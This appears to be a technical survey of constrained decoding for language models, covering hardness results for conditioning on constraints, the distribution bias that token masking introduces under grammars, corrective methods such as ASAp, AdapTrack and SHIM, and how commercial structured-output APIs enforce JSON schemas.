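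The difficulty comes from ambiguity, where a grammar can build the same string in more than one way. Rivaud and Pachet (2017), in *Sampling Markov Models under Constraints*, show that it already arises with a nondeterministic automaton, in which one symbol may lead to several next states. Their automaton has one branch for each condition in a formula, and each branch accepts the assignments that break its condition. An assignment that breaks three conditions therefore has three accepting paths, so a backward pass that adds up paths counts it three times.

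If every string has only one derivation, no string is counted twice. Rivaud and Pachet give an exact method for Markov chains under unambiguous grammars, and its running time is proportional to the cube of the sequence length. Exact counting for nondeterministic automata is #P-hard, as Sun and Meel (2026) note in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, but the count can be approximated efficiently.

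Requiring repetition can cause the same problem. In *Sampling Markov Models under Binary Equality Constraints Is Hard*, Rivaud, Pachet and Roy (2016) generated chord sequences with a Markov chain learned from 232 Beatles songs. One task required 11 chords in which the first, fourth, eighth and ninth were the same and the sixth matched the seventh. Their sampler removed impossible chords after each choice. It found valid sequences quickly, but the frequencies with which it produced them were strongly biased. They prove that exact sampling is #P-hard if the user can require any set of positions to match.

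Some patterns of repetition still take little computation to enforce. If the last four chords of a 12-chord sequence must repeat the first four, the program can run a separate backward pass for each possible first chord and use the results to choose it. The running time is then proportional to the length of the sequence times the cube of the number of possible chords.

### How far the hardness results reach

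Like Kim and colleagues' theorem, these results cover only the worst case, and they rule out a fast exact method only if P ≠ NP. Pachet and Roy's proof also treats the model as part of the input, so it doesn't show that any particular trained model is hard to condition on a particular length. If a model ends at the required position 2% of the time, rejection sampling takes 50 draws on average to produce an exact sample from the model's distribution conditioned on that length.

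Conditioning can still be hard when the model's weights are fixed, because the formula can be given in the prompt instead. A fixed model that could follow the recipe above for any formula in its prompt would be just as hard to condition. The proofs don't address how often ordinary prompts create anything similar, which is an empirical question.

A related result doesn't rely on P ≠ NP, but it assumes that the sampler can only query the model, not inspect how it works. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a generator of D binary digits under the rule that the number of 1s must be even. The first D − 1 digits are fair coin tosses. The last digit makes the number of 1s even if the earlier digits match a secret string, and odd otherwise. Querying shorter prefixes reveals nothing about the secret string, so the sampler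 can find a valid output only by trying full-length guesses. The expected number of queries roughly doubles with each extra digit, even though a two-state automaton can check the rule.

Other rules are easy for every left-to-right model, including fixed opening words and any rule that depends only on a short beginning of the text. The program can check these rules before generating the rest.

Whether Z is easy to approximate depends on how one measures the error. For any model and any checkable rule, about 18,400 draws are enough to estimate Z to within 0.01 with at least 95% confidence, but that is of little use if Z is one in a million. Estimating Z to within a factor of two is NP-hard in Pachet and Roy's construction, because the estimate would have to be zero when the formula has no solution and positive when it has one.

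Nie and colleagues bound how much errors in estimated future validity can change the distribution used to choose a token. Let δ be the largest error for any allowed token and Φ the average future validity under masking. If δ < Φ, the token distribution is within δ/(Φ − δ) of the correct one in total variation. With δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.02 when Φ is 0.5. When Φ is 0.02, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. Errors at successive tokens can also add up.

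Results can be much better than this bound guarantees. In a test with bracket strings and a toy model, Nie and colleagues estimated future validity from eight trial continuations of each candidate token. Some estimates were off by more than 0.5, too far for the bound to apply, but the total variation distance from the conditional distribution was only 0.018, compared with 0.418 for masking. The method took about 86 model calls per token, which they consider too slow for ordinary use.

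A sampler can also keep errors from accumulating by revisiting its choices. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes a 1989 result by Sinclair and Jerrum on sampling uniformly from the solutions to problems such as logical formulas. Their sampler, a random walk that can undo choices as well as make them, can reach high accuracy even if the counts that guide it are wrong by a large factor, as long as that factor grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. It still needs those counts, and for logical formulas in general, even rough relative counts are NP-hard to compute.

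### Filling a gap before a fixed ending

Suppose a writer wants a model to complete "She put the ___ back in its case and tightened the strings on her bow." A left-to-right model can easily continue from "She put the", but the rest of the sentence is a condition on its future output. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of a filling is

P(filling | beginning, ending) ∝ P(filling | beginning) × P(ending | beginning, filling)

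For a gap of one token, a program can try every token in the vocabulary and compute how likely the model is to write the ending after each one. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this means scoring 50,000 candidates for a one-token gap and 2.5 billion for a two-token gap. In a Markov chain, the probability of the ending depends only on the last symbol of the filling, so a single backward pass across the gap replaces trying every filling.

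Pachet and Roy show that the length rule is a special case of the general problem. If the beginning is empty, the ending is just the end marker, and the total length is fixed at L, then filling the gap exactly means sampling from the model's outputs of length L. A general method that did this by reweighting tokens from left to right would have to compute the same #P-hard quantities.

Practical systems avoid this computation. Pachet and Roy cite Anticipation-RNN, a music generator that uses a separately trained model to account for future constraints, and text systems trained or fine-tuned to fill blanks. DeepBach, which composes chorales in the style of Bach, repeatedly resamples individual notes given the notes around them. These systems can fill gaps convincingly, but their outputs don't in general follow the conditional distribution of an existing left-to-right model.

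## Masking tokens to fit a grammar: valid outputs from the wrong distribution

Widely used tools for generating structured text, such as XGrammar and Outlines, rely on token masking alone because future validity is hard to compute for a language model. The rule is usually a grammar, such as that of a programming language or a data format. Masking adds little computation to generation, and every finished output fits the grammar. However, masking can change the relative probabilities of valid outputs by factors in the hundreds.

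### How the mask works

The program has to track where the text stands in the grammar. Özgü and colleagues illustrate this with a small language for operations on bits, in which "(bvand s t)" is a valid expression. Once the model has written the opening bracket, a component called the parser records that an operator can come next. The model may write that operator in pieces, starting with the tokens "b" and "v". The parser can't advance until the operator is complete, so a second component, the lexer, tracks the unfinished word. After "bv", the operator could still be bvand, bvlshr or bvor.

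Each step of generation then goes as follows:

1. The program updates the parser and lexer with the latest token.
2. It finds the allowed tokens. In the definition Alpay and Senturk use, a token is allowed if at least one valid text begins with the text so far followed by that token. The end marker is allowed only if the text is already complete and valid.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
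4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, A, and draws a token.

For example, if the only allowed tokens have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, then A is 0.08 and the rescaled probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

Under this definition, the grammar never causes a dead end, although a length limit can still cut the text off before it is complete. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars with the same valid texts always produce the same masks, so the way a developer writes the grammar doesn't affect the output. It can greatly affect the running time, however. They give two grammars that both accept every string of a's and b's. The work per token stays constant with one, but with the other, any program that keeps all possible parses available must do work that grows with the square of the text's length.

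The allowed set depends only on whether a valid completion exists. The probability that the base model would write one plays no part.

### Seventeen valid strings

Park and colleagues named the task of sampling faithfully under a grammar "grammar-aligned decoding". They use five-bit strings to illustrate the problem. If the first bit is 1, the other four can be anything. If the first bit is 0, the rest must be 0 too. So 16 of the 17 valid strings start with 1.

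Suppose the base model gives each bit an equal chance of being 0 or 1. All 32 strings then have the same probability, so the conditional distribution gives each valid string 1/17. With a mask, the first bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because both values are allowed. If it is 0, the mask forces the other four bits to be 0. The string 00000 therefore has probability 1/2, which is 8.5 times its conditional probability, and each of the other valid strings has probability 1/32. The total variation distance from the conditional distribution is 1/2 − 1/17, or about 0.44.

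Park and colleagues also tried this grammar on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, with a prompt asking for a binary string that ends in 1. The model's strings ended in 1 about 90% of the time without the mask but only 30% of the time with it, because so many of the masked outputs were 00000.

A rule that sets a budget causes a similar bias. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) considers three fair bits of which exactly one must be 1. Masking produces 100 half the time instead of a third of the time, because the first bit is again a coin toss. Nie and colleagues calculate a larger case, with 30 independent bits that are each 1 with probability 0.7 and a limit of fifteen 1s. The first bit should be 1 in 48% of outputs, but with masking it is 1 in 70%. Masking tends to use up the 1s early, so the rest of the string must be 0s. The total variation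 distance from the correct distribution is 0.909. This bias is easy to avoid, because an automaton with 496 states can track the position and the number of 1s so far, and the backward pass computes the exact probabilities in less than a millisecond.

### The distortion factor

Masking divides the probability of each chosen token by that step's A. Over a whole output x, these divisions multiply:

masked probability of x = P(x) / (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ)

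The conditional probability of x is P(x)/Z, so masking produces x too often by a factor of

Z / (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ)

In the example with 17 strings, Z is 17/32. For 00000, A is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so the product is 1/16 and the factor is 8.5. For a string that starts with 1, every A is 1 and the factor is 17/32.

Masking therefore favors the valid outputs along which the mask removed the most probability. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a single line of code. A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, needs the function that computes the rank of a matrix. Older versions called it matrix_rank, but in version 2.0 only linalg.matrix_rank works. The base model gives the old name a probability of 57.44%, the new name 19.21%, and an unrelated function, matrix_power, 0.20%. After exact conditioning, the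 new name would still be 96 times as likely as matrix_power.

With a mask, the model starts with "matrix" 60% of the time, which the mask allows because matrix_power also starts that way. After the underscore, 99.59% of the probability is on "rank", which the mask removes. Rescaling then multiplies the probability of each remaining token by more than 200. As a result, the model writes matrix_power 57.70% of the time and the correct function 20.12% of the time.

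Recording the product of the A values takes almost no extra computation, and the product's average over masked outputs equals Z. In the example with 17 strings, the product is 1/16 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages to 17/32. Particle methods use this product as a weight to correct the sample.

Alpay and Senturk prove that masking gives the correct probabilities at a given step exactly when the chance of ending with a valid output is the same after every allowed token, because rescaling cancels a factor that all the tokens share. That shared chance can be small. Suppose a model begins 99% of its answers with a greeting, and the grammar requires an opening brace. The mask removes 99% of the probability at the first step without causing bias there, because every valid output starts with the same token.

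When future validity varies, the KL divergence of the masked token distribution from the correct one is at most the logarithm of the ratio between its largest and smallest values. If the ratio is two, the divergence at that step is at most 0.69 nats. For the first bit in the 17-string example, the ratio is 16, so the bound is 2.77 nats, and the actual divergence is 0.75 nats.

### Why speculative decoding keeps the bias

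Many services speed up a large model with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. If p(v) is the large model's probability of token v and r(v) is the small model's, the program keeps a drafted token v with probability min(1, p(v)/r(v)). Otherwise, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is larger than r, with probability proportional to p − r.

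The small model's choices don't affect the final distribution. The chance that the program drafts v and keeps it is the smaller of p(v) and r(v), and the replacements supply the rest of p(v). Developers therefore call the method lossless. But when a service masks both models, p is the large model's masked distribution, so speculative decoding reproduces the masked distribution. Nie and colleagues checked this in 33 combinations of model and grammar, and the outputs were always within a total variation distance of 0.007 of the masked distribution.

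They measured the distance between the masked and conditional distributions in several experiments, whose results aren't directly comparable:

| Base model | Valid outputs | Method | Distance under masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 988 strings of balanced brackets | Estimate from 5,000 outputs | 0.996 |
| Qwen3-8B | Four JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts each | Exact calculation | 0.174 to 0.681 |
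| Toy language model | The same 988 bracket strings | Estimate from 10,000 outputs | 0.418 |

One of the four JSON formats has only three valid texts, each reporting a status. The status is "error" 8.8% of the time under the conditional distribution, but 26.8% of the time with masked speculative decoding. In another format, masking raised the share of one type of record from 1.7% to 43.8%.

Speculative decoding can also sample from the conditional distribution if the program weights the large model's probabilities by future validity before checking the draft. Nie and colleagues did this for the four JSON formats, where a program can list every valid text and compute future validity exactly. The average distance fell from 0.350 to 0.017 and speed from 92 to 81 tokens per second. Listing the valid texts isn't feasible for formats with long free-text fields.

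They used the toy model to compare ways of estimating future validity. With masking alone, the strings were on average about twice as long as they should have been. Using exact future validity reduced the distance from 0.418 to 0.014, which is about what sampling noise alone would produce. An estimate that needs no extra model calls reduced it only to 0.359. For each candidate token, this estimate adds up the probabilities of the tokens that would be allowed next, using the probabilities the model has already computed for the current position. On three of four small JSON formats, it increased the distance.

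### Learning from earlier outputs

Park and colleagues propose a sampler called ASAp that estimates future validity from its own outputs. It starts as ordinary masking, with an estimate of 1 for every allowed token. After each output, it updates the estimate for every prefix of that output, from longest to shortest. The new estimate is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the token's base probability times the estimate for the prefix extended by that token. Forbidden tokens contribute zero.

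In the uniform 17-string example, suppose the first output is 00000. The estimate after an initial 0 then falls from 1 to the true value, 1/16, and the next output starts with 0 with probability 1/17. In general, the estimates start too high and approach the true values as the program draws more outputs. The first output for any new prompt is as biased as it would be with masking alone.

In tests on program synthesis and sentence parsing, Park and colleagues found that ASAp often produced outputs with a higher probability under the base model than masking did. Later comparisons were less favorable. Özgü and colleagues drew 100 outputs for each of 14 grammars, and ASAp ended up further from the conditional distribution than masking did on 11 of them. Li and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs for most problems and found no clear improvement over masking on three of four sets of tasks.

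According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), progress is slow partly because the sampler must encounter each error before it can account for it, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with length. This doesn't explain why ASAp would do worse than masking. A likely cause is that the estimates fall only for branches the sampler has visited. Unvisited branches keep their initial estimate of 1, so the sampler shifts towards them even if they are no better.

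### Going back to change an earlier token

AdapTrack, from Li and colleagues, uses the same kind of estimates but applies them to the output in progress. When the mask removes probability at the current step, the program recalculates the probabilities of the tokens it has already chosen. If a token's probability has fallen from p to p′, the program keeps it with probability p′/p and otherwise switches to a different token at that position.

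In the PyTorch example, masking out "rank" lowers the probability of starting with "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%. The program therefore keeps "matrix" less than 1% of the time. Usually it goes back to the start of the function name and picks another token, most likely the one that leads to linalg.matrix_rank.

The method also gives the right probability in the uniform 17-string example. Half of all attempts start with 0, and the program keeps that 0 at the next four steps with probabilities 2/3, 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17. The product of all five numbers is 1/17. Li and colleagues prove that every returned output is valid and that the outputs the program has explored keep their correct relative probabilities.

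The main test uses 419 functions from TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, that have longer names in version 2 than in version 1. The model had to complete a call to each function without knowing the version, while the mask allowed only names that exist in that version. The model gave one answer per function, using greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step instead of drawing one at random. For version 2, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave the right name 7.2% of the time without a mask, 18.4% with one and 54.9% with backtracking. Backtracking increased the average number of model calls per answer from 5.0 to 7.9.

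That test was designed to target the weakness of masking. On 1,000 real GitHub files that use these functions, the improvement over masking was smaller, from 35.6% to 49.3%. On HumanEval, a set of general programming problems, the mask enforced TypeScript's type rules. The share of problems solved on the first try was 65.4% without a mask, 64.2% with one and 69.2% with backtracking.

Backtracking can't fix a wrong rule. On another set of programming problems, the model StarCoder2-7B solved 56.7% without a mask, 52.1% with one and 54.4% with backtracking. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to limitations of the type checker. The sampler can't produce a correct program that the checker rejects, however faithfully it samples from the rest.

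### Predicting validity from the parser

Özgü and colleagues train a small model to predict future validity, so the program doesn't have to learn it again for each prompt. Their method, SHIM, uses what the masking software already has: the parser's state, the lexer's state and the candidate token. For each grammar, they draw 1,000 unmasked outputs from the language model and label every step by whether the finished text was valid. Fitting the small model to these labels takes at most five minutes. During generation, the program multiplies each allowed token's probability by the prediction and rescales. Forbidden tokens stay at zero, so the validity guarantee still holds.

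Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with Mistral-7B-Instruct on 14 grammars for bit operations. The simpler version, a logistic regression, came closer to the conditional distribution than masking did on 12 of them. Its average KL divergence was 0.038, compared with 0.165 for masking and 0.351 for ASAp. It took 2.5 seconds per output, while masking took 3.0 and ASAp 16.6. They suggest that SHIM was faster than masking because it avoided choices that force long completions. They also tried four database queries. SHIM came closer than masking on three, but masking did better on the fourth, the only one that combined several tables.

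These divergences probably understate the bias of masking. Özgü and colleagues compared the methods only on valid texts that the base model had produced in 1,000 draws, and rescaled the probabilities to sum to one over those texts. If masking often produces a valid text that the base model almost never writes, as with matrix_power, the comparison probably leaves that text out.

SHIM also does not guarantee the correct distribution. It gives the same prediction for a candidate token after any two texts that leave the parser and lexer in the same state, even if the language model would continue those texts very differently. Pachet's example with the symbols 2 and 3 shows that merging contexts this way can produce a larger error than ignoring future validity.

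### Training the model under the mask

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the language model instead. For each training input, the model samples three outputs with the mask on, and beam search, which extends several promising partial texts in parallel, supplies a fourth. A frozen copy of the base model then scores each output on two probabilities. The first is the probability of the output given the input, computed without the mask, so valid but improbable outputs score low. The second is the probability of the input given the output, which lowers the score of generic outputs that would suit almost any input. Training makes the outputs with the best combined scores more likely.

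Each new grammar requires new training, but generation then takes no extra model calls because the program uses an ordinary mask and greedy decoding. Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into written labels for signs, classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in text. Training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points out of 100 compared with untrained models using the same mask. The smallest model's translation score rose from 34.2 to 57.0. On the names task, the largest model improved from 75.2 to 78.7, but the untrained model reached 85.7 with beam search.

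The training is designed to reward good answers, not to reproduce the base model's conditional distribution. The trained model's masked outputs are valid, but we can infer little from their frequencies about their relative probabilities in the base model.

### When one good answer is enough

Many users would accept valid outputs from the wrong distribution. A program that needs one database query for one customer doesn't need the correct frequencies over thousands of queries, and if it uses greedy decoding, it doesn't sample at all. Its user wants the best valid query, so the conditional distribution matters only if it helps to find that query.

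Sampling from the exact conditional distribution doesn't always help. When Nie and colleagues repeated the bracket experiment with an exact calculation, the distance between the masked and conditional distributions was 0.99995. The conditional distribution put almost all its probability on the empty string, which counts as balanced because it has no unmatched brackets. An exact sampler would therefore have returned the empty string virtually every time, whereas masking returned it about once in 20,000 outputs. Masking would be much better for someone who wanted brackets. The base model gave valid strings so little probability that their relative probabilities were of little use.

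Tuccio and colleagues found mixed results in a more practical setting. They drew ten masked outputs per input and weighted them to correct the bias of masking and to account for how well each output predicted the input. Compared with greedy masking, this improved classification and the names task but lowered the translation score from 33.9 to 30.2. Because the weights combined two changes, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the bias.

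The bias clearly matters when someone uses the output frequencies. If a team uses masking to generate test data for a payment system, or to estimate how often a model would report an error, the frequencies will be wrong even though every record is valid. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

Masking can also spoil a single answer. In the TensorFlow test, greedy decoding with a mask failed on many functions that the same model completed correctly with backtracking. The risk is greatest when the model's most probable answer is invalid but shares its first tokens with a valid answer that the model rates as improbable. By the time the mask blocks the invalid answer, the decoder has already committed to the wrong first tokens. Parys and colleagues found a five-point gap between masking and rejection sampling on database queries, which suggests that this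 also happens with ordinary grammars.

A developer can look for the problem by drawing several masked outputs for the same prompt and comparing their products of A values. If the products are similar, masking has roughly preserved the outputs' relative probabilities. If one output has a much smaller product than the others, masking has inflated its probability relative to theirs. This comparison can't reveal a good answer that masking has made too rare to appear among the outputs drawn.

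## JSON schemas in commercial interfaces: what the promise of valid output covers

Most developers who rely on token masking send a commercial model a request with a JSON schema attached, and the provider builds the grammar and applies the mask. JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data, and JSON Schema is a language for describing which JSON texts are acceptable. For example, a hotel's booking program might accept only objects such as {"guest": "Ana Ruiz", "nights": 3}. Its schema would list the two fields, mark both as required, and use the keyword "minimum" to require at least one night.

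### What the providers promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer this feature as "structured outputs". OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, promises that responses will always follow the schema. Anthropic's guide of the same name promises output that is "always valid". Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* describes adherence to a schema as guaranteed.

These promises don't apply when a model refuses a request for safety reasons, because it then writes a refusal instead of the JSON object. OpenAI returns refusals in a separate field. Anthropic marks them with the stop reason "refusal", but the request still counts as successful and the customer still pays for the tokens. A program that checks only whether the request succeeded would try to read the refusal as data.

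A response can also reach its token limit before the object is complete. The API then returns only the beginning of a valid object, with a stop reason showing that the limit was reached. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* guarantees that the output matches the schema if the model does not refuse and the response is not interrupted.

Anthropic lists another exception, which produces no error and no special stop reason. When a schema gives a fixed list of permitted strings, Claude may return one with different capitalization, such as "Conversation Topic 3" instead of "Conversation topic 3". A program that sorts messages by exact label would then find no match.

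Each provider also supports only part of JSON Schema:

| Rule in the schema | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's *Structured outputs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest number | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | No | Yes |
| Number of items in a list | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Pattern that a string must match | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | Simple patterns | Not among the listed keywords |
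| Fields that may be absent | No, but a field may be null | Up to 24 per request | Yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic return an error if a schema uses an unsupported keyword. The booking schema would work with OpenAI's standard models, but Anthropic's interface would reject it because it doesn't support the keyword "minimum".

Most helper functions in Anthropic's software libraries work around this by removing the unsupported keyword, stating the limit in the field's description, and sending the simplified schema. The model's input then includes the one-night minimum, but the mask allows any whole number. Some helpers check the response against the original schema afterwards, but the TypeScript helper jsonSchemaOutputFormat doesn't, so it would accept a booking for zero nights without an error.

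None of these rules ensures that the contents are true. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values to fill the fields if the input is unrelated to the schema. For example, if someone sends the booking program a recipe, it may return a valid reservation with invented details.

### From a schema to a mask

An engine first translates the schema into a grammar. A required field becomes a part that every object must contain, and a list of permitted values becomes a choice between fixed strings. The engine must then determine which tokens the grammar allows at each step. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so checking them all every time would be slow.

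XGrammar does most of its token checking in advance (Li, Dong and colleagues, *XGrammar-2*, 2026). For each state of the grammar, it sorts the vocabulary into tokens that are always allowed, those that are never allowed, and those whose status depends on the surrounding context. During generation, it looks up the first two groups and checks only the third.

When a token runs past the end of one grammar rule into the next, whether it is valid depends on both rules. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, give an example from a video game script. One rule ends with an opening bracket and the next begins with a curly brace, but the model's vocabulary contains "({" as a single token. An engine that requires every token to fit within one rule has to forbid it, so the model must write two tokens where it would normally write one. An engine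 that checks only the beginning of the token can accept one whose ending breaks the next rule. Li, Rahili and Zhao find this second fault in an earlier method.

The solution is called token healing. The program lets the last token of a rule match only in part. It then removes that token, stores the characters that matched, and requires the next token to start with them. In the example, it stores the opening bracket. The model can then generate "({" again if the next rule allows a curly brace, or another token that starts with that bracket if it doesn't.

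### What compilation and checking cost

Compiling a schema can take much longer than generating the answer. AWS warns customers that the first request with a new schema can take about 90 seconds. Anthropic stops compiling after 180 seconds and returns an error if a schema is too complex. Optional fields are a common cause of complexity, since each one roughly doubles part of the grammar. Ten optional fields can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations.

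Providers therefore store compiled grammars and reuse them. Anthropic keeps each one for 24 hours after its last use. Editing a field's description doesn't trigger a new compilation, but changing the schema's structure does. So does changing the set of tools, the outside functions a model can call by writing their names and inputs in a fixed format.

This kind of storage helps little if every request offers different tools. Li, Dong and colleagues simulated 100 requests, each with 100 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No request could reuse an earlier request's whole grammar, but 80% of the grammars' parts had appeared before. XGrammar-2 stores these parts separately and postpones most of the work for each state until generation reaches it. It also represents long repetitions compactly, because a list of up to 1,000 items could otherwise need a separate state for every possible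 count.

They measured the effect of adding each technique in turn, on a large collection of real schemas:

| Version of the engine | Preparation time | Time to produce a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 4,960 ms | 0.05 ms |
| Postpones work until needed | 612 ms | 0.72 ms |
| Also reuses stored parts | 535 ms | 0.33 ms |
| Also compresses repetitions | 5 ms | 0.13 ms |

Postponing the work shortened the wait before the first token but made each mask slower, and the other two techniques recovered most of the lost speed. For a model that takes 15 ms per token, a 0.13 ms mask adds less than 1%. In a test of complete tool calls, XGrammar-2 stayed within 6% of the speed of unconstrained generation. These figures come from the engine's own developers.

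Li, Rahili and Zhao avoid compiling a table of tokens. Their program picks a token using the model's ordinary probabilities, checks it, and picks another only if the first fails. The result has the same distribution as masking, and the first choice usually passes because modern models write correct code most of the time. In tests on programs whose rule changes with every segment, their method was more than three times as fast as two methods that compile each rule.

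A constraint can speed up generation. When the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the name of a required field, the engine can insert it without running the model for each token. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports generation times for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on descriptions of software functions. Generation took 15.4 ms per token without constraints and 6.4 ms with an engine called Guidance, but 30.3 ms with another engine, Outlines, after 3.5 seconds of compilation.

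### Accepting a schema and enforcing it

JSONSchemaBench contains 9,558 real schemas from public GitHub projects, the Washington Post's publishing system, the cloud software Kubernetes and other sources. Geng and colleagues used it to test four open engines and the interfaces of OpenAI and Google, in the versions available in late 2024. They left out two of the benchmark's ten collections, one because it was too easy and the other too hard.

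For each schema, they recorded whether the engine accepted it without an error and whether the resulting output was valid. The open engines all used the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which wrote one output per schema by greedy decoding. Compilation and generation each had a limit of 40 seconds. In this table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of schemas accepted, and the second is the percentage with a valid output:

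| Engine | Function descriptions | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 90 | 100 / 65 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 90 / 86 | 60 / 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 85 / 75 | 61 / 39 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 86 / 59 | 47 / 3 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 91 / 79 | 69 / 28 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 30 / 29 | 9 / 9 |
| Gemini (Google) | 86 / 86 | 8 / 7 | Under 1% |

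On the largest schemas in the table, XGrammar accepted the most but produced valid output for fewer than half of those it accepted. OpenAI accepted only 9%, but its output was valid every time. We can't compare the two directly because OpenAI's interface used a different model. The gap between schemas accepted and schemas with valid output also includes outputs that never finished. Geng and colleagues attribute most of Outlines' failures to timeouts, which users can at least see.

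A valid output doesn't prove that the engine enforced the schema. The model got 90% of the function descriptions right without an engine. Geng and colleagues therefore also ran the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with hand-written objects known to be valid or invalid. They fed each object to the engine token by token to see whether the mask would allow it.

The tests Geng and colleagues used fall into 43 categories, most of which cover one keyword. XGrammar returned compilation errors in only 3 categories but allowed at least one invalid object in 38. Guidance returned compilation errors in 25 categories and allowed an invalid object in only one. Geng and colleagues released the benchmark through the Guidance project, so they had an interest in the result, although anyone can rerun the tests. The tested versions are old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

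An engine can enforce its grammar correctly and still return invalid output without an error if that grammar is looser than the schema. Suppose the engine skips the keyword "minimum" when it translates the booking schema, so the grammar allows any whole number of nights. If the model writes {"guest": "Ana Ruiz", "nights": 0}, every token passes the mask and the object closes normally, even though the schema's minimum rules out zero nights.

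The interface doesn't enforce the skipped keyword, so the user has to rely on the model's tendency to follow it. The model may follow it often enough that testing misses the problem. If the model writes an invalid number of nights once in a thousand bookings, a test of 100 bookings has a 90% chance of finding no such errors.

Deployed systems have had silent failures too. In a 2025 thread on Google's developer forum, *Structured output not working via the OpenAI compatible layer*, users reported that from October 28 Gemini sometimes ignored their schemas. In one case, the schema required a field called "answer", but the model returned a list containing a field called "story", with the normal stop reason. A later poster announced improvements and asked users to try again.

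Li, Dong and colleagues report problems with running llguidance, the engine behind Guidance, inside the serving software SGLang. Qwen3-0.6B returned empty outputs, and Llama-3.1-8B drifted from English into other languages. A schema check would probably miss the language change, since a text field usually accepts any language.

### Does a required format make answers worse?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions made language models worse at reasoning. Will Kurt replied that the decline came from poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues tested this on three of the disputed tasks, using Kurt's prompts and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The output was an object with a reasoning field followed by an answer field, so the model could work through the problem before answering.

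With these prompts, masking did not lower accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model scored 80.1% without an engine and 81.6% to 83.8% with one. On joining the last letters of names, it scored 50.7% without an engine and 51.2% to 54.0% with one. On tracking objects as people swap them, it scored 52.6% without an engine and 52.6% to 55.9% with one. The model and task stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the engine's effect fairly well, but only for a schema that leaves room for reasoning.

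A mask can still make an answer wrong in principle. Geng and colleagues imagine a model that is about to write "89,000" in a field that doesn't allow commas. After "89", the mask removes the comma, and the model may then add too many zeros and write "890000".

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, argue that the mask itself is mainly to blame for lost accuracy. They propose draft-conditioned decoding, in which the model first answers freely and then writes the structured output under a mask, with its draft in view. They tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. These are some of their results, in percent, on MATH500, a set of harder math problems:

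| Model | Format described in prompt: answer correct | Format described in prompt: correct and valid | Mask: correct and valid | Draft, then mask: correct and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Reddy and colleagues point to the drop from the first column to the third, which is 27.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute it to masking because describing the format in the prompt lowered that model's score by only 0.2 points compared with a plain prompt. But the first column doesn't account for whether the output was valid. When an answer had to be both correct and valid, describing the format without a mask did no better than masking for any of these four models. Reddy and colleagues also tried a prompt with worked examples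 and no mask. This did clearly better than masking for Qwen2.5-1.5B (21.6% to 15.0%) and slightly better for Qwen2.5-7B (44.2% to 43.6%), but worse for the other two. On this test, turning the mask off would have helped a developer who needs valid JSON only with examples in the prompt, and only with some models.

Results on other tasks were mixed. On GSM8K, compared with describing the format in the prompt, the mask raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 76.8% to 80.9% but lowered Qwen2.5-14B's from 91.1% to 86.4%. Writing a draft first beat ordinary masking for every model on all four sets of problems, and raised the average score from 32.9% to 43.5%.

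The draft requires extra computation, so part of its advantage could come from the additional tokens the model generates. To test this, Reddy and colleagues took a majority vote over 13 answers produced with ordinary masking. On GSM8K, voting raised the average score for masking from 64% to 73%, still below the 78% from one draft and one structured answer.

They attribute the benefit to a higher probability on allowed tokens, the quantity A from the previous section. A model that would naturally begin with "The answer is" gives little probability to an opening brace, and a draft makes the brace more likely. But a small A causes no bias at the opening brace, because every valid output starts with it. The draft improves accuracy mainly by changing the context from which the model answers, which does not bring the output closer to the original model's conditional distribution.

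*CRANE*, by Banerjee and colleagues (2025), also lets the model reason freely before applying the format. According to Reddy and colleagues, it lets the model alternate between free and constrained text, but has no advantage over ordinary masking if the format must apply from the first token.

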